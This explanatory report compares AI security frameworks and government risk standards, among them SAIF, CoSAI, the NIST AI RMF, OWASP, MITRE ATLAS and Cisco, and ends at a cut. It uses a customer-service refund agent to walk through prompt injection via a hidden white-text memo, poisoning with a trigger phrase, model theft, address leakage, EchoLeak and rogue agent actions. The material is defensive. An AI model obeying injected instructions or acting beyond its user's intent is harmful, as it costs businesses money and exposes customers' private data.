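# Industry security frameworks for AI systems and government risk standards

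## What an AI security framework is and who writes them

An AI security framework is a published, structured list of the risks to AI systems and the controls against them. A control is a technical or organisational measure meant to prevent, detect or limit a security failure. Encrypting a file is a control, and so is a rule that a manager must approve large payments. Companies write these frameworks, usually based on their own security practices. The best known is Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF), from 2023. Industry groups also write them, chiefly the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), which now maintains part of the work Google began.

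Governments mostly write risk standards instead. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, publishes the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), a voluntary guide to identifying, weighing and governing the risks of AI. It leaves the choice of particular controls to the organisation. Anyone who has to secure an AI system, or judge whether somebody else has secured it, will probably need both security frameworks and risk standards, which overlap and share vocabulary in confusing ways. CoSAI calls the existing guidelines a patchwork, "often inconsistent and siloed". CoSAI was founded to address this problem, so it has some reason to emphasise it, but the description is fair.

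### What AI adds to ordinary software security

An AI product is still software, with servers that need patching and accounts that need passwords, so most of what a security team already does carries over. Google argues for a separate framework because traditional measures "may not address the new dimensions" of AI. Those dimensions are essentially training data, model weights, and inputs that can act as instructions.

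Reviewers can read the code that programmers write for ordinary software, but a model's behaviour comes from training on an enormous number of examples. Developers collect many of these from the open web, where anyone can publish anything. Nobody can read all of the examples, and it is hard to trace a finished model's unwanted behaviour back to the document that caused it.

The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and together they amount to the model. Anyone who copies the files containing them has the result of the expensive training and can run the model without its owner's safeguards.

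Inputs are the most unusual of the additions. A language model takes in the developer's instructions, the user's question and any documents it reads as a single stream of text. Developers mark off their own instructions, and training makes models give those more weight, but this doesn't guarantee that a model will prioritize them.

SQL injection is an older attack in which someone types a fragment of a database command into a web form and the database executes it. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the user's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. In its 2023 launch post for SAIF, Google suggested adapting defences of this kind, such as input sanitisation (stripping or neutralising dangerous characters), to attacks on language models. That advice now looks weak, because an attack can be a polite English sentence with no dangerous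 characters to strip out, and filters that look for suspicious wording catch only some attempts.

There is also a more theoretical reason to treat AI differently. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI. NIST presented the proof as support for continuously monitoring and updating AI systems, rather than relying only on a security check before launch.

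### Four attacks on a customer-service agent

A retailer might use an AI agent to run its customer-service inbox. An AI agent is a system in which a model chooses and carries out actions through software tools. The retailer buys the model from a vendor and has no part in training it. The agent reads customers' emails, searches the order database and can issue refunds of up to $200.

*Prompt injection* is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. A user can type it directly, or it can be hidden in material the model reads. Suppose a customer emails a retailer about a late parcel and adds, in white letters on a white background, a note styled as a company memo saying that the order qualifies for a full refund, to be issued now. The retailer's AI agent reads the note and refunds $200. The attacker didn't need to steal a password or break into a server, and a hundred such emails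 would cost the retailer $20,000.

*Data poisoning* means planting corrupted examples in the data a model learns from. An attacker might post hundreds of invented customer-service conversations on public forums, all showing the company granting requests that contain a certain odd phrase. The vendor collects the forum pages, the model learns the pattern, and months later the retailer's agent grants requests that contain the phrase. Ordinary testing would probably miss it, because the model behaves normally until someone uses the phrase.

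*Model theft*, which Google calls model exfiltration, is the copying of the model's weights. For example, an intruder takes over an employee's account at the vendor and downloads the files. The vendor bears most of the loss, but the retailer suffers indirectly because the thief can privately test thousands of injected emails on the stolen copy and send only the one that works.

*Leakage of sensitive data* happens when a system discloses information it should withhold. Google describes this risk in terms of training data. For example, a model that learned from real support emails may reproduce a customer's address from one of them. The retailer's agent could also leak an address more directly, if someone writes in under another customer's name to ask where a parcel went and the agent looks up the order and replies with the home address.

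The attacks combine easily, since an attacker can use an injected email to tell the agent to send out order records just as well as to pay a refund. Responsibility for preventing them is also split between the retailer and the vendor. The retailer can do a lot about injection and leaks from its own database, but very little about poisoning or theft at the vendor, beyond choosing the vendor carefully and putting terms in the contract. Google wrote SAIF for both organisations that create AI products and those that only use them, and much of reading any framework is working out which of the two a given control is for.

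OASIS Open (2024), the standards body that hosts CoSAI, also included scaled abuse and inference attacks in the coalition's scope when it announced the group. An inference attack uses a model's answers to work out private facts about its training data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out NIST's taxonomy of attacks and mitigations and is the natural place to look for official definitions.

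### Five kinds of document

People call nearly all of these publications "frameworks" or "standards", but those labels are a poor guide to what a document contains and whom it binds. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, and Google's launch post described it as the industry's first AI certification standard. The European Union's AI Act is a law that includes cybersecurity requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk. The table uses prompt injection as the test case.

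| Kind of document | What it offers on a threat such as prompt injection | Example | Usual issuer | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat catalogue | How the attack works, its variants, what an attacker needs | NIST's adversarial machine learning taxonomy | Government institutes, non-profits | Nobody |
| Control framework | Measures against it, such as limits on an agent's actions | SAIF | Companies, industry groups | Nobody, unless a contract requires it |
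| Risk-management standard | A process for deciding who owns the risk, how much to accept and when to look again | AI RMF | Government standards agencies | Usually nobody |
| Certifiable standard | Requirements on the organisation that an outside auditor can check | ISO/IEC 42001 | International standards bodies | Organisations that want the certificate |
| Law | A duty to secure certain systems, mostly in general terms | EU AI Act | Legislatures | Everyone within its scope |

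AI security frameworks, in the sense used so far, belong in the second row, though most also include a list of threats.

The rows overlap in practice. NIST, a US government agency, publishes a control framework as well as the taxonomy and the AI RMF. This framework, SP 800-53, is a large catalogue of security controls, and NIST is now writing overlays that select and adjust those controls for AI systems. US federal agencies must apply SP 800-53 to their own systems, while a private retailer may ignore it unless a contract requires it.

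Google's page on SAIF shows how easily people can confuse the different kinds of framework. Google describes SAIF as a way to help meet "forthcoming standards", and gives the AI RMF as an example of one. But NIST had published the AI RMF some months before SAIF appeared, and an organisation cannot really "meet" it as it can meet ISO/IEC 42001, because the AI RMF has no pass mark or certificate.

Executive orders cause a similar problem because they are binding, but only on the government. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs federal agencies to harden government infrastructure against AI-enabled risks and to work with the private sector on AI security. An agency's security chief has to act on the order. The retailer does not have to, although the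 order may well affect what its suppliers offer later.

### From the AI RMF to guidance on agents

NIST published the AI RMF, which covers security alongside subjects such as safety, privacy and fairness, in January 2023. Google followed with SAIF on 8 June 2023 (SiliconANGLE, *Google releases Secure AI Framework to help companies protect AI models*, 2023). Google describes SAIF as a public version of the framework it uses internally to secure its own AI. SAIF therefore draws on long practice at very large scale, but its contents also reflect one company's way of working.

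CoSAI, launched on 18 July 2024, was an attempt to involve more organizations in writing AI security frameworks. Adkins and Venables (2024) presented it as the next step after SAIF in *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations*. The founding sponsors included Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, IBM, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic. Anyone may contribute to the technical work, but the board that approves official publications consists of one voting representative from each sponsor and one from the technical steering committee. Firms that sell AI therefore hold many of the votes on which security guidance is published. They know the systems best, but they also have an interest in controls that customers can adopt without buying less.

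CoSAI started with three workstreams, on the software supply chain, preparing defenders for AI-enabled attacks, and risk governance. It has since added a fourth, on secure design patterns for agents. Government guidance has also moved toward covering agents. In August 2025, NIST published a concept paper for its AI overlays. The project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists five proposed use cases, including one for single agents and one for several agents working together. In December 2025, NIST released a preliminary draft of its *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), which adapts the agency's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI.

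Publication sped up in the autumn of 2026. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), published jointly by NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), gives ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of agents. Its central term covers only significant actions that neither the operator nor an adversary instructed. If an attacker's email contains injected instructions that make the retailer's agent pay a refund, the refund therefore falls outside the definition. That limit is sensible for a laboratory worried about what its agents do without instruction, but a retailer could easily assume from the title that the document covers its main problem, attackers who instruct its agent.

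In November, NIST (2026) released a draft of the next edition of its attack taxonomy, which now focuses on agents and has a separate index of attacks on them. NIST set a comment deadline of 18 December. In December, NIST (2026) released a draft successor to the AI RMF.

When NIST last updated its overlays page, in October 2026, the page offered an annotated outline for predictive AI (systems that classify or forecast) and still listed both agent overlays as proposals. A retailer that wants an official American list of controls for its refund agent therefore has to work largely from drafts and fill the gaps from industry frameworks.

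### Why official titles now read "SI"

Several of the titles above contain the words "Super Intelligence". On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), that requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". Giella (2026) explained in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order applies to the executive branch's websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory papers. It gives the new term the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives that people have set.

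So "SI" in a federal title means all AI, including spam filters and the retailer's refund agent. In the technology industry, "superintelligence" usually refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities.

Dickey noted in *AI by any other name?* that the new term leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a new definition. California's governor ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Federal agencies mix the terms. NIST has retitled its 2017 topic page *Super intelligence*, but the page still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name. NIST has also left its earlier publications unaltered, so old and new titles will coexist for years.

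| Earlier name | Name since the order |
|---|---|
| Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) | Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS) |
| NIST AI 100-2, the attack taxonomy | NIST SP 2400-102 (draft) |
| AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 | SI Risk Management Framework 2.0 (draft successor) |
| NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) |
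| NSA's AI Security Center | Super Intelligence Security Center (SISC) |

Readers of SP 800-53 may also be confused by the abbreviation "SI". That catalogue has long used it as the code for its System and Information Integrity family of controls, which has nothing to do with the order. SI-10, for example, covers checking the information that a system accepts as input, and it applies to a payroll program as much as to a language model.

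## Finding a system's risks with Google's framework

Google launched SAIF with six general principles, which it calls core elements, and now also publishes a risk map that connects the parts of an AI system to 15 risks and 24 controls. Someone securing a system will spend most of their time on the map.

### Six core elements

Google addresses the elements to a whole organisation rather than to the team behind one product. In plainer language than the originals, they are:

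1. Extend existing security foundations to AI. Keep the protections that already work for ordinary software, and train staff to adapt them.
2. Bring AI into detection and response. Monitor what goes into and comes out of models, and use intelligence about attackers to anticipate what they will try.
3. Automate defences, since attackers will probably use AI to work at a larger scale.
4. Harmonise controls across platforms, so that every AI application in the organisation gets the same protection.
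5. Adapt controls through fast feedback. Test constantly, learn from incidents and run red-team exercises, in which an organisation attacks its own systems to find weaknesses.
6. Assess AI risks in the context of the business process around them, from the origin of the data to the system's behaviour in use.

Auditing a company against this list would be hard. The retailer could claim to follow the third element by buying almost any security product with AI in it. The sixth is more useful in practice. An injected email would do little more than produce a strange draft if the retailer's model only drafted replies for an employee to send, but the same email would cost the retailer $200 once the model was connected to the refund system.

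### The map's four components

The map divides an AI system into four areas, which Google's *SAIF risk map components* page breaks down into twelve parts. *Data* covers the original sources, the filtering and processing, and the resulting training data. *Infrastructure* covers the model's code and software frameworks, its training and evaluation, the storage for data and models, and the serving systems that run the finished model. *Model* covers the model itself, input handling (which screens what goes in), and output handling (which screens what comes out). *Application* covers the product people use and any agents or tools it calls.

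Google's *SAIF Map* page also splits the diagram across the middle. The bottom half shows how a model is made and mostly concerns *model creators*, who train or tune models. The top half shows how a model reaches users and mostly concerns *model consumers*, who build products on models. The retailer is a model consumer under these definitions, even though its customers are the ones who talk to the agent.

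Google's *Focus on Agents* provides a second, more detailed diagram for agents. It separates the instructions that set the agent's limits, the reasoning core that plans its actions, the memory, tools and reference documents it draws on, and the final step that displays its answer. The extra detail is useful because, for example, an attacker's instruction stored in an agent's memory of past conversations can keep affecting the agent long after it has read the email that carried the instruction.

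### Fifteen risks

The definitions below are shortened from Google's *Risks* page, and the last column lists who Google says can mitigate each risk. "ML" stands for machine learning.

| Risk | Definition | Who can mitigate it |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Someone alters training data to degrade a model, skew its results or plant a hidden trigger | Creator |
| Unauthorized training data | A creator trains a model on data it had no right to use for that purpose | Creator |
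| Model source tampering | Someone alters the model's code, weights or the software it depends on | Creator |
| Excessive data handling | An organisation collects, keeps or shares more user data than its policies or the law allow | Creator |
| Model exfiltration | Someone steals the model itself | Both |
| Model deployment tampering | Someone alters the systems that deploy and run the model | Both |
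| Denial of ML service | Someone overloads the system with too many queries, or very expensive ones | Consumer |
| Model reverse engineering | Someone recreates a model by studying its answers | Consumer |
| Insecure integrated component | An attacker exploits a flaw in software connected to the model | Consumer |
| Prompt injection | Instructions planted in the input change what the model does | Both |
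| Model evasion | Small changes to an input make the model misjudge it | Both |
| Sensitive data disclosure | The model reveals private data from its training, its instructions or its users | Both |
| Inferred sensitive data | The model works out private facts about a person that were not in its training data | Both |
| Insecure model output | An application passes on the model's output without checking it properly | Consumer |
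| Rogue actions | An agent does something its user did not intend, by accident or because of an attack | Consumer |

Some of the framework's risks are easy to confuse. Model exfiltration means copying a model's files, whereas reverse engineering means sending the model thousands of questions and training another model to imitate its answers. An insecure integrated component might be a refund tool that accepts requests without checking who sent them. A rogue action can happen even when every connected tool works as designed, because the agent can request the wrong action.

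The list also goes beyond security in the usual sense to include risks that need no attacker, such as training on unlicensed data or keeping users' messages too long. Google illustrates excessive data handling with Samsung, which banned ChatGPT after discovering that private source code had leaked through prompts.

### From a risk to a control

Google's *SAIF Risk Map* tour gives three entries for each risk. *Introduced* lists the parts of the system where the risk can enter, *Exposed* lists the parts where somebody can notice or encounter it, and *Mitigated* lists the parts where an organisation can reduce it.

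Data can be poisoned before a company collects it, during processing or in storage. The creator may discover the poisoning while filtering the data or evaluating the model, or it may become apparent only later, when the finished model misbehaves. Mitigation belongs early, in cleaning the data and controlling who can change it. The retailer becomes involved only at the end, when its agent starts granting odd requests.

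Google calls prompt injection "an inherent risk in AI models", so nobody can eliminate it the way a creator can clean a data set. Google's mitigations, which apply to training, input handling and output handling, only lower the chance that an attack works.

The controls fall into six groups. Data, infrastructure, model and application controls address particular risks, and Google's *Controls* page lists the risks each one addresses and whether creators, consumers or both can implement it. Assurance controls, such as red teaming and incident response, apply to all risks, as do nearly all the governance controls, such as staff training. Three of the 24 controls are for creators alone, and consumers need the four infrastructure controls only "if storing models", so 17 controls remain for a company that neither trains nor stores a model.

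The risks and controls pages do not fully agree, so it is useful to check both. The risks page lists three controls for sensitive data disclosure, while the controls page links eight to it, including limits on what an agent may access. Someone who read only the risks page would miss those limits, which are probably the retailer's best protection against leaking an address. Google also assigns excessive data handling to creators on one page but lists two controls against it that consumers can implement on the other.

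### The self-assessment and its limits

Google's *Risk Self Assessment* is a 13-item questionnaire for organisations that don't want to start from the full map. It begins with how the organisation uses generative AI. The other questions cover the management of training and user data, the inventory and protection of models, defences against mass malicious queries, secure design, adversarial testing (trying hostile inputs on the system), and whether the organisation runs agents.

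The resulting report sorts the risks into those relevant to the organisation and those it has mitigated. Under each risk, the report shows the related questions, usually with some suggested controls. Users can share the report, and Google does not collect their answers.

This process involves no evidence. Several questions are about whether the organisation has "robust" management or access controls, but they don't define "robust", so two managers at the same retailer could both answer honestly and get different reports. The question about adversarial testing covers only whether the organisation does it, so a company whose agent failed every test could truthfully answer yes.

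The report connects that question to five risks, and it is the only question behind two of them, model evasion and insecure model output. A generous yes is presumably enough to move both to the mitigated list. The obvious control for insecure output is to check the output, but no question covers that. For rogue actions, the only question is whether the organisation has agents, so the retailer cannot record that it has limited what its agent can do.

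Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment* fills much of this gap. Its seven questions cover two risks, rogue actions and sensitive data disclosure. They concern the agent's identity and access rights, its logs, human oversight, the model's built-in safeguards, restrictions inside its tools, screening of inputs and outputs, and testing against prompt injection. Six of the questions come with an explanation of how the measure helps, but the "mitigation" given for testing only repeats the question.

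Google describes both questionnaires as a way to "start conversations", which is about right. The retailer's security manager could fill them in quickly and learn which subjects to raise with the developers. A customer or insurer who received the finished report should treat it as the retailer's own account of itself.

### Drawing the refund agent and striking out risks

The manager would learn more from working through the map by hand, starting with a drawing of the system. The retailer reaches the vendor's model through an API, a connection that lets one company's software send requests to another's, so the vendor holds the model and all the data and infrastructure components. The retailer owns the inbox application, the agent's instructions, the order-search tool, the refund tool, any stored conversations, and any filters it puts before and after the model. Google draws input and output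 handling inside the model area, but the retailer can and should build its own filters around the model it buys.

The drawing should show who can write to each part. Anyone can send an email to the inbox, but only a few employees can change the agent's instructions. The emails and the instructions still end up in the same prompt.

Next the manager removes the risks that belong to the supplier. These include data poisoning, unauthorized training data and model source tampering, which only the creator can mitigate. The manager also removes model exfiltration and deployment tampering. Google lists both as shared, but the infrastructure controls against them apply to consumers who store models, and the retailer stores none. Excessive data handling stays on the list, despite what the risks page says about creators, because the retailer keeps thousands of customers' emails.

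When the retailer strikes out a risk, whoever negotiates the vendor's contract becomes responsible for it. The decision to strike it out also applies only to the current design. If the retailer later tunes the model on its own past emails, the retailer becomes a creator for that purpose and poisoning goes back on the list. A similar risk arises if the agent starts consulting a library of help articles. Google warns that an attacker who corrupts such a library can steer the agent's answers.

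### Ranking the ten that remain

SAIF offers little help with ranking risks. Google doesn't estimate how often each risk leads to a loss. Its "real examples" of prompt injection and sensitive data disclosure are research demonstrations rather than attacks on companies. The retailer has to judge for itself how easily someone could cause each failure and how much damage it would do.

Rogue actions and sensitive data disclosure belong at the top of the retailer's list. A rogue action pays out money. Disclosing a home address might cost the retailer less, but it could endanger a customer who is hiding from a violent former partner, and a refund can't reverse that. Prompt injection ranks with these two risks because it is the easiest way to cause either one, but an agent can also cause them without an attacker. For example, it might misread a complaint and refund the wrong order, which a control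 that only checks for injected text would not prevent.

Insecure integrated components, insecure model output and excessive data handling rank in the middle. The refund tool may have flaws, a reply might contain a malicious link copied from an incoming email, and old conversations accumulate in storage. Denial of service would be a nuisance, but employees could answer emails by hand for a day. Inferred sensitive data matters little while the agent discusses parcels. Reverse engineering mostly threatens the vendor's business. Model evasion ranks last for now, but it should move up sharply if the agent starts judging customers' photographs of damaged goods, because people can doctor them.

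### Choosing controls

The table takes the three leading risks and turns SAIF's controls into things the retailer could build. The amounts are illustrative.

| Risk | SAIF control | What the retailer does |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Input validation and sanitization | Removes invisible text from emails and screens the rest for known attacks |
| Prompt injection | Adversarial training and testing | Sends the agent its own injected emails before launch and after every model update |
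| Rogue actions | Agent permissions | Has the refund tool check each claim against order and courier records, and caps automatic refunds at $1,000 a day |
| Rogue actions | Agent user control | Requires an employee to approve any refund above $50 |
| Rogue actions | Agent observability | Logs each refund together with the email that led to it |
| Sensitive data disclosure | Agent permissions | Limits order searches to the signed-in customer's own orders and leaves out the address |
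| Sensitive data disclosure | Output validation and sanitization | Blocks replies that contain an address or card number |
| Sensitive data disclosure | User data management | Deletes old emails and logs on a schedule |

The controls against prompt injection are the weakest in the table. In *Security Assurance in the Age of Generative AI*, a white paper on Google's own practice, Grzelak, Olive and Pande explain why testing cannot prove that such controls work. A model may answer the same prompt differently on different days, and good results on a sample of inputs don't rule out bad behaviour on an input that an attacker has crafted. The retailer should still run the tests, since an agent that is vulnerable to known attacks is not ready for launch. It should then design the rest of the system assuming that some emails with injected instructions will succeed.

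Permissions provide most of that protection. Suppose the refund tool accepts only an order number, and an ordinary program then looks up the courier's record and works out what the retailer owes. The fake memo in white letters can mislead the model about whether a parcel was late, but it doesn't affect the program's calculation. Some claims, such as a broken vase, can't be checked against a database, and for those the retailer needs the limits. In the earlier example, a hundred injected emails cost $20,000. If refunds above $50 need approval, the attacker has to ask for $50 or less each time to avoid it, and a daily cap of $1,000 stops the payments after twenty $50 refunds. However, honest customers have to wait once the cap is reached, and a spiteful attacker could use it up every morning.

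Google's approval rule asks for "user approval" of actions an agent takes on the user's behalf, which makes sense for a personal assistant that serves its user. In a customer-service inbox, the user may be a thief who would approve their own fraudulent refund, so the retailer has to read "user" as its own employee. An employee who approves three hundred refunds an hour is unlikely to catch much, so the threshold for requiring approval has to be high enough that employees still read what they approve.

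The main decision affecting disclosure is whose access rights the agent uses when it searches the database. If the agent searches under its own account, it can see every order, and anyone who writes a plausible email could get another customer's details. Curry and Beanish, in *Implementing Secure AI Framework Controls in Google Cloud*, recommend passing the user's identity through to the connected tools whenever users have different permissions. That applies here because each customer may see only their own orders. A sender's email address is easy to forge, so the retailer would have to send people a sign-in link before discussing an order, which will annoy some customers. Leaving delivery addresses out of the search results would cause almost no inconvenience by comparison, because the agent can explain that a parcel is out for delivery without knowing where it is going.

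### What Google says it does itself

Grzelak and colleagues describe how Google checks that its controls work, through four functions that use one another's results. Threat intelligence staff study attackers and their methods, red teams try those methods on Google's systems, vulnerability managers turn the findings into automatic scans, and detection and response staff watch for attacks that get past the existing controls. Engineers then fix the problems these groups find.

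The paper is most useful where Grzelak and colleagues admit a technique's limits. One popular method uses a second model to judge the first model's answers, but they warn that an attacker may be able to pass hostile text through the first model to the judge. They recommend adding a layer of ordinary, predictable code that engineers can test in the usual way around the model. For agents, they say filtering adds a layer of safety, but the fundamental assurance comes from a sandbox, a closed environment that strictly limits what the software inside it can reach. That supports the retailer spending more on its refund tool than on its email filter.

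The paper offers little evidence that SAIF works. Grzelak and colleagues give no figures on incidents at Google, before or after it adopted any of these practices. Readers learn what a large and experienced security department considers sensible, which is somewhat useful, but they can't tell which practices were effective.

Curry and Beanish's guide, which Google published in December 2025, is more concrete. For each of the 24 controls, a part called "What we do" describes the protections already built into Google's cloud and models, and a part called "What you should consider" lists what the customer has to set up. For input validation, for example, Google trains its Gemini models to resist hostile prompts. The customer can add Model Armor, a Google service that screens prompts and responses, or have a smaller, faster model check each message before the main model reads it.

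The division between the two parts also shows how much Google leaves to its customers. Curry and Beanish make the application's developer mainly responsible for obtaining users' consent to an agent's actions. Customers also have to monitor their AI applications and respond to incidents. For example, a retailer that bought everything in the guide would still have to decide which refunds need approval.

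### Does SAIF favour Google's products?

Curry and Beanish call SAIF's controls "technology-agnostic", meaning that an organisation can apply them with any supplier's tools. A sceptic could point out that the same guide maps every control to Google offerings, including paid red-team exercises and incident response from its subsidiary Mandiant. The guide's conclusion says the close fit between SAIF and Google Cloud is "no accident", because SAIF grew out of Google's internal practice. The short statement of the six elements also names three Google products, though only as examples of what Google does.

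All the controls in the retailer's table can be built without Google. A programmer can write the refund checks in any language and on any cloud, and deleting old emails takes no special product. The definitions on the controls page don't name a supplier either. On this point, the sceptic is wrong about the framework but right about the guide, which is openly a catalogue for Google's customers. A retailer on another cloud gets the same list of controls but has to find its own way to implement them.

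SAIF assigns the risk of rogue actions to model consumers alone, which may also suit Google, since it sells models as well as cloud services. Yet the agent self-assessment includes a question about whether the model has built-in safeguards against prompt injection, and Google describes these safeguards as "a strong initial protection against rogue actions". Customers can choose a model that has them, but only its creator can train them in. So the table of risks ought to list creators as responsible for rogue actions too. Nothing suggests that Google left them out on purpose, and consumers do hold the most powerful controls. But a retailer negotiating with a vendor should not accept SAIF's table as proof that rogue actions are the retailer's responsibility alone.

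### The donation to CoSAI

Google donated its SAIF data, including the map that is now the CoSAI Risk Map, to CoSAI on 16 September 2025, according to OASIS Open's *Google Donates Secure AI Framework (SAIF) Data to Coalition for Secure AI* (2025). Some secondary pages, such as *Google SAIF*, date the donation to 2024, perhaps because CoSAI launched that year. CoSAI (2025) committed to continue updating and expanding the map.

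The donation weakens the charge of favouritism because CoSAI has more than 45 partner organisations, including Google's competitors Microsoft and Amazon. Google still has influence, since one of its employees co-chairs CoSAI's governing board with a Cisco employee. Google also continues to publish its own version of the map, so there are now two versions.

The list of risks changed little at first. CoSAI (2025), dated 5 November 2025, kept the same 15 risks and names but added the stage of a system's life at which each risk arises, the kind of harm it does, and the access an attacker needs. For instance, prompt injection needs only the access of an outsider or an ordinary user, while data poisoning usually needs a place in the supply chain or special privileges. These details provide some of the help with ranking risks that Google's version lacks. CoSAI also linked risks and controls to four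 outside frameworks, including NIST's AI RMF, but cautioned that these links were best efforts and that the frameworks' owners had not endorsed them.

The larger difference is that CoSAI now uses seven roles, which it calls personas, in place of creator and consumer. The personas, such as model provider and application developer, define who owns a control and, unlike Google's two labels, who suffers from a risk. The finer division should help companies like the retailer, which Google's framework calls a "consumer" along with firms that host and run models on their own servers. The changeover is incomplete. As of June 2026, CoSAI's guide to the map introduces the seven personas near the top but still assigns controls to "Model Creator or Model Consumer" further down.

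CoSAI has also retired its copy of the old self-assessment, which relied on the two original roles. Its replacement, the Risk Map Explorer, lets users find the personas that fit them and then shows the related risks and controls. It doesn't give a score or verify anything, but a list of risks is harder to mistake for a pass than a list headed "mitigated".

In October 2025, CoSAI also gave agents more space on its main map by replacing a single box for agents and plugins with separate components for reasoning, tools, memory and reference documents. Google keeps these components in its supplementary diagram. CoSAI acknowledges that its map simplifies some things. It treats initial training and later tuning as one step, and it doesn't show supply-chain problems separately because they can affect nearly every stage.

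A technical team will notice the change in format first. Google publishes web pages, while CoSAI keeps the components, risks, controls and personas in YAML, a plain-text format that both people and programs can read. CoSAI generates its tables and diagrams from those files. Automatic checks look for broken links between controls and the risks they address, a kind of mismatch found in Google's separate pages. A developer at the retailer could load the files into the company's issue tracker and attach each open task to a named risk.

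Google's pages are easier to read and explain more, so they suit a first pass. CoSAI's files are the better base for an analysis the retailer wants to maintain over several years. Contributors will revise those files, so the retailer should note which version it used. Otherwise, nobody will be able to tell a year later whether a risk is missing because the manager removed it or because CoSAI hadn't added it yet.

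## Choosing frameworks by the threats they cover

The retailer's manager now has a ranked list of ten risks, all in Google's terms. Other publishers group the risks differently and include some threats missing from Google's list. Working through all of their frameworks would take months, so it helps to know first what each one is for.

| Framework | What one entry describes | Who it is mainly for | Example entry |
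|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | A common risk in software built on language models | Developers | LLM06, Excessive Agency |
| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | A risk in systems that act through tools | Developers of agents | ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack |
| MITRE ATLAS | A technique that attackers use | Threat analysts and red teams | AML.T0029, Denial of AI Service |
| AI Controls Matrix | A control and who is responsible for it | Compliance teams, auditors, suppliers | Input validation |
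| Cisco's Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework | An attacker's goal, or a method of reaching it | Security teams planning tests | AITech-1.1, Direct Prompt Injection |

### OWASP's lists for developers

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit known for its list of the ten most serious security risks in web applications. It now publishes two top-ten lists for AI as well. The Top 10 for LLM Applications covers software built on large language models. Prompt injection ranks first in the 2025 edition, which also includes Excessive Agency, or giving an agent more authority than it needs, such as the power to delete records without oversight. The 2026 Top 10 for Agentic Applications covers systems that plan and act through tools.

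The agentic list starts with Agent Goal Hijack, in which an attacker changes what the agent is trying to do. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) illustrates it with EchoLeak, a chain of flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot that allowed a single crafted email to make Copilot send data to an outsider without the user clicking on anything. The retailer's agent also reads email from strangers, so this entry applies to it.

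Each item on a top-ten list needs several measures. LatticeFlow, a company that evaluates AI systems, breaks the ten risks into 41 controls in its version of the list, *OWASP Agentic Top 10*, including four for goal hijacking. A top-ten list is still the easiest of these documents to give to a programmer, because it describes mistakes programmers can avoid. But it is a poor basis for a whole security programme, because it doesn't help anyone work out which systems they have or who is responsible for them.

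### Catalogues of attacks from MITRE and Cisco

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATLAS, the Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems. It is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's widely used catalogue of how intruders break into ordinary computer networks. ATLAS groups attackers' techniques under tactics, the stages of an attack, such as reconnaissance or exfiltration. Nguyen and colleagues count 14 tactics and report that MITRE added 19 techniques in spring 2025, including several for poisoning the documents a model looks up. ATLAS also includes case studies and suggested mitigations.

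*CIA+TA Risk Assessment for AI Reasoning Vulnerabilities* (2025) pairs one of these techniques, Denial of AI Service, with OWASP's entry on Unbounded Consumption. ATLAS describes what an attacker does to overload a system, while OWASP describes the application's weakness, the lack of a limit on how much of the service one person can use. A red team would use ATLAS to plan an attack, and a developer would read OWASP and add a limit.

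ATLAS does not tell an organisation how to judge its own defences. Huang, Halak and Kang (2026) point out in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* that ATLAS's mitigations are abstract, so an assessor has to decide which files, settings or logs would prove that a mitigation is in place. Two assessors could easily choose different evidence.

Cisco's catalogue is newer and more finely divided. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) arranges attacks in four levels: 19 objectives, 40 techniques, 112 subtechniques, and procedures, which are the exact instructions and tools an attacker uses. It gives no count of procedures because there are too many and they change too fast. Direct Prompt Injection is one of four techniques under the Goal Hijacking objective. Another objective, Communication Compromise, covers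 intercepting, altering or faking messages between an AI system and its users.

Chang and colleagues wrote the framework for a wide audience, from developers to compliance staff, but it seems most useful for planning tests. A red team can pick an objective that would hurt the business and work down to particular attacks. The framework also includes 25 categories of harmful content, which the other documents in the table mostly leave out. The retailer might want those if it worries that its agent could insult customers as well as overpay them.

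### The AI Controls Matrix

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, released the AI Controls Matrix in July 2025 as an extension of its matrix for cloud services. At launch it had 243 control objectives in 18 domains. A typical entry, such as the one on input validation, states what an organisation should have in place and which party should provide it, for example the cloud provider, the model provider or the company that builds the application.

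That division of responsibility is useful to the retailer, which depends on a vendor for its model. The matrix is also the most natural choice for a company that expects to need a certificate. But 243 objectives are a lot for a small team with one agent, and many concern ordinary matters, such as data centres and staff, that the retailer probably already manages under other rules.

### How sixteen frameworks scored

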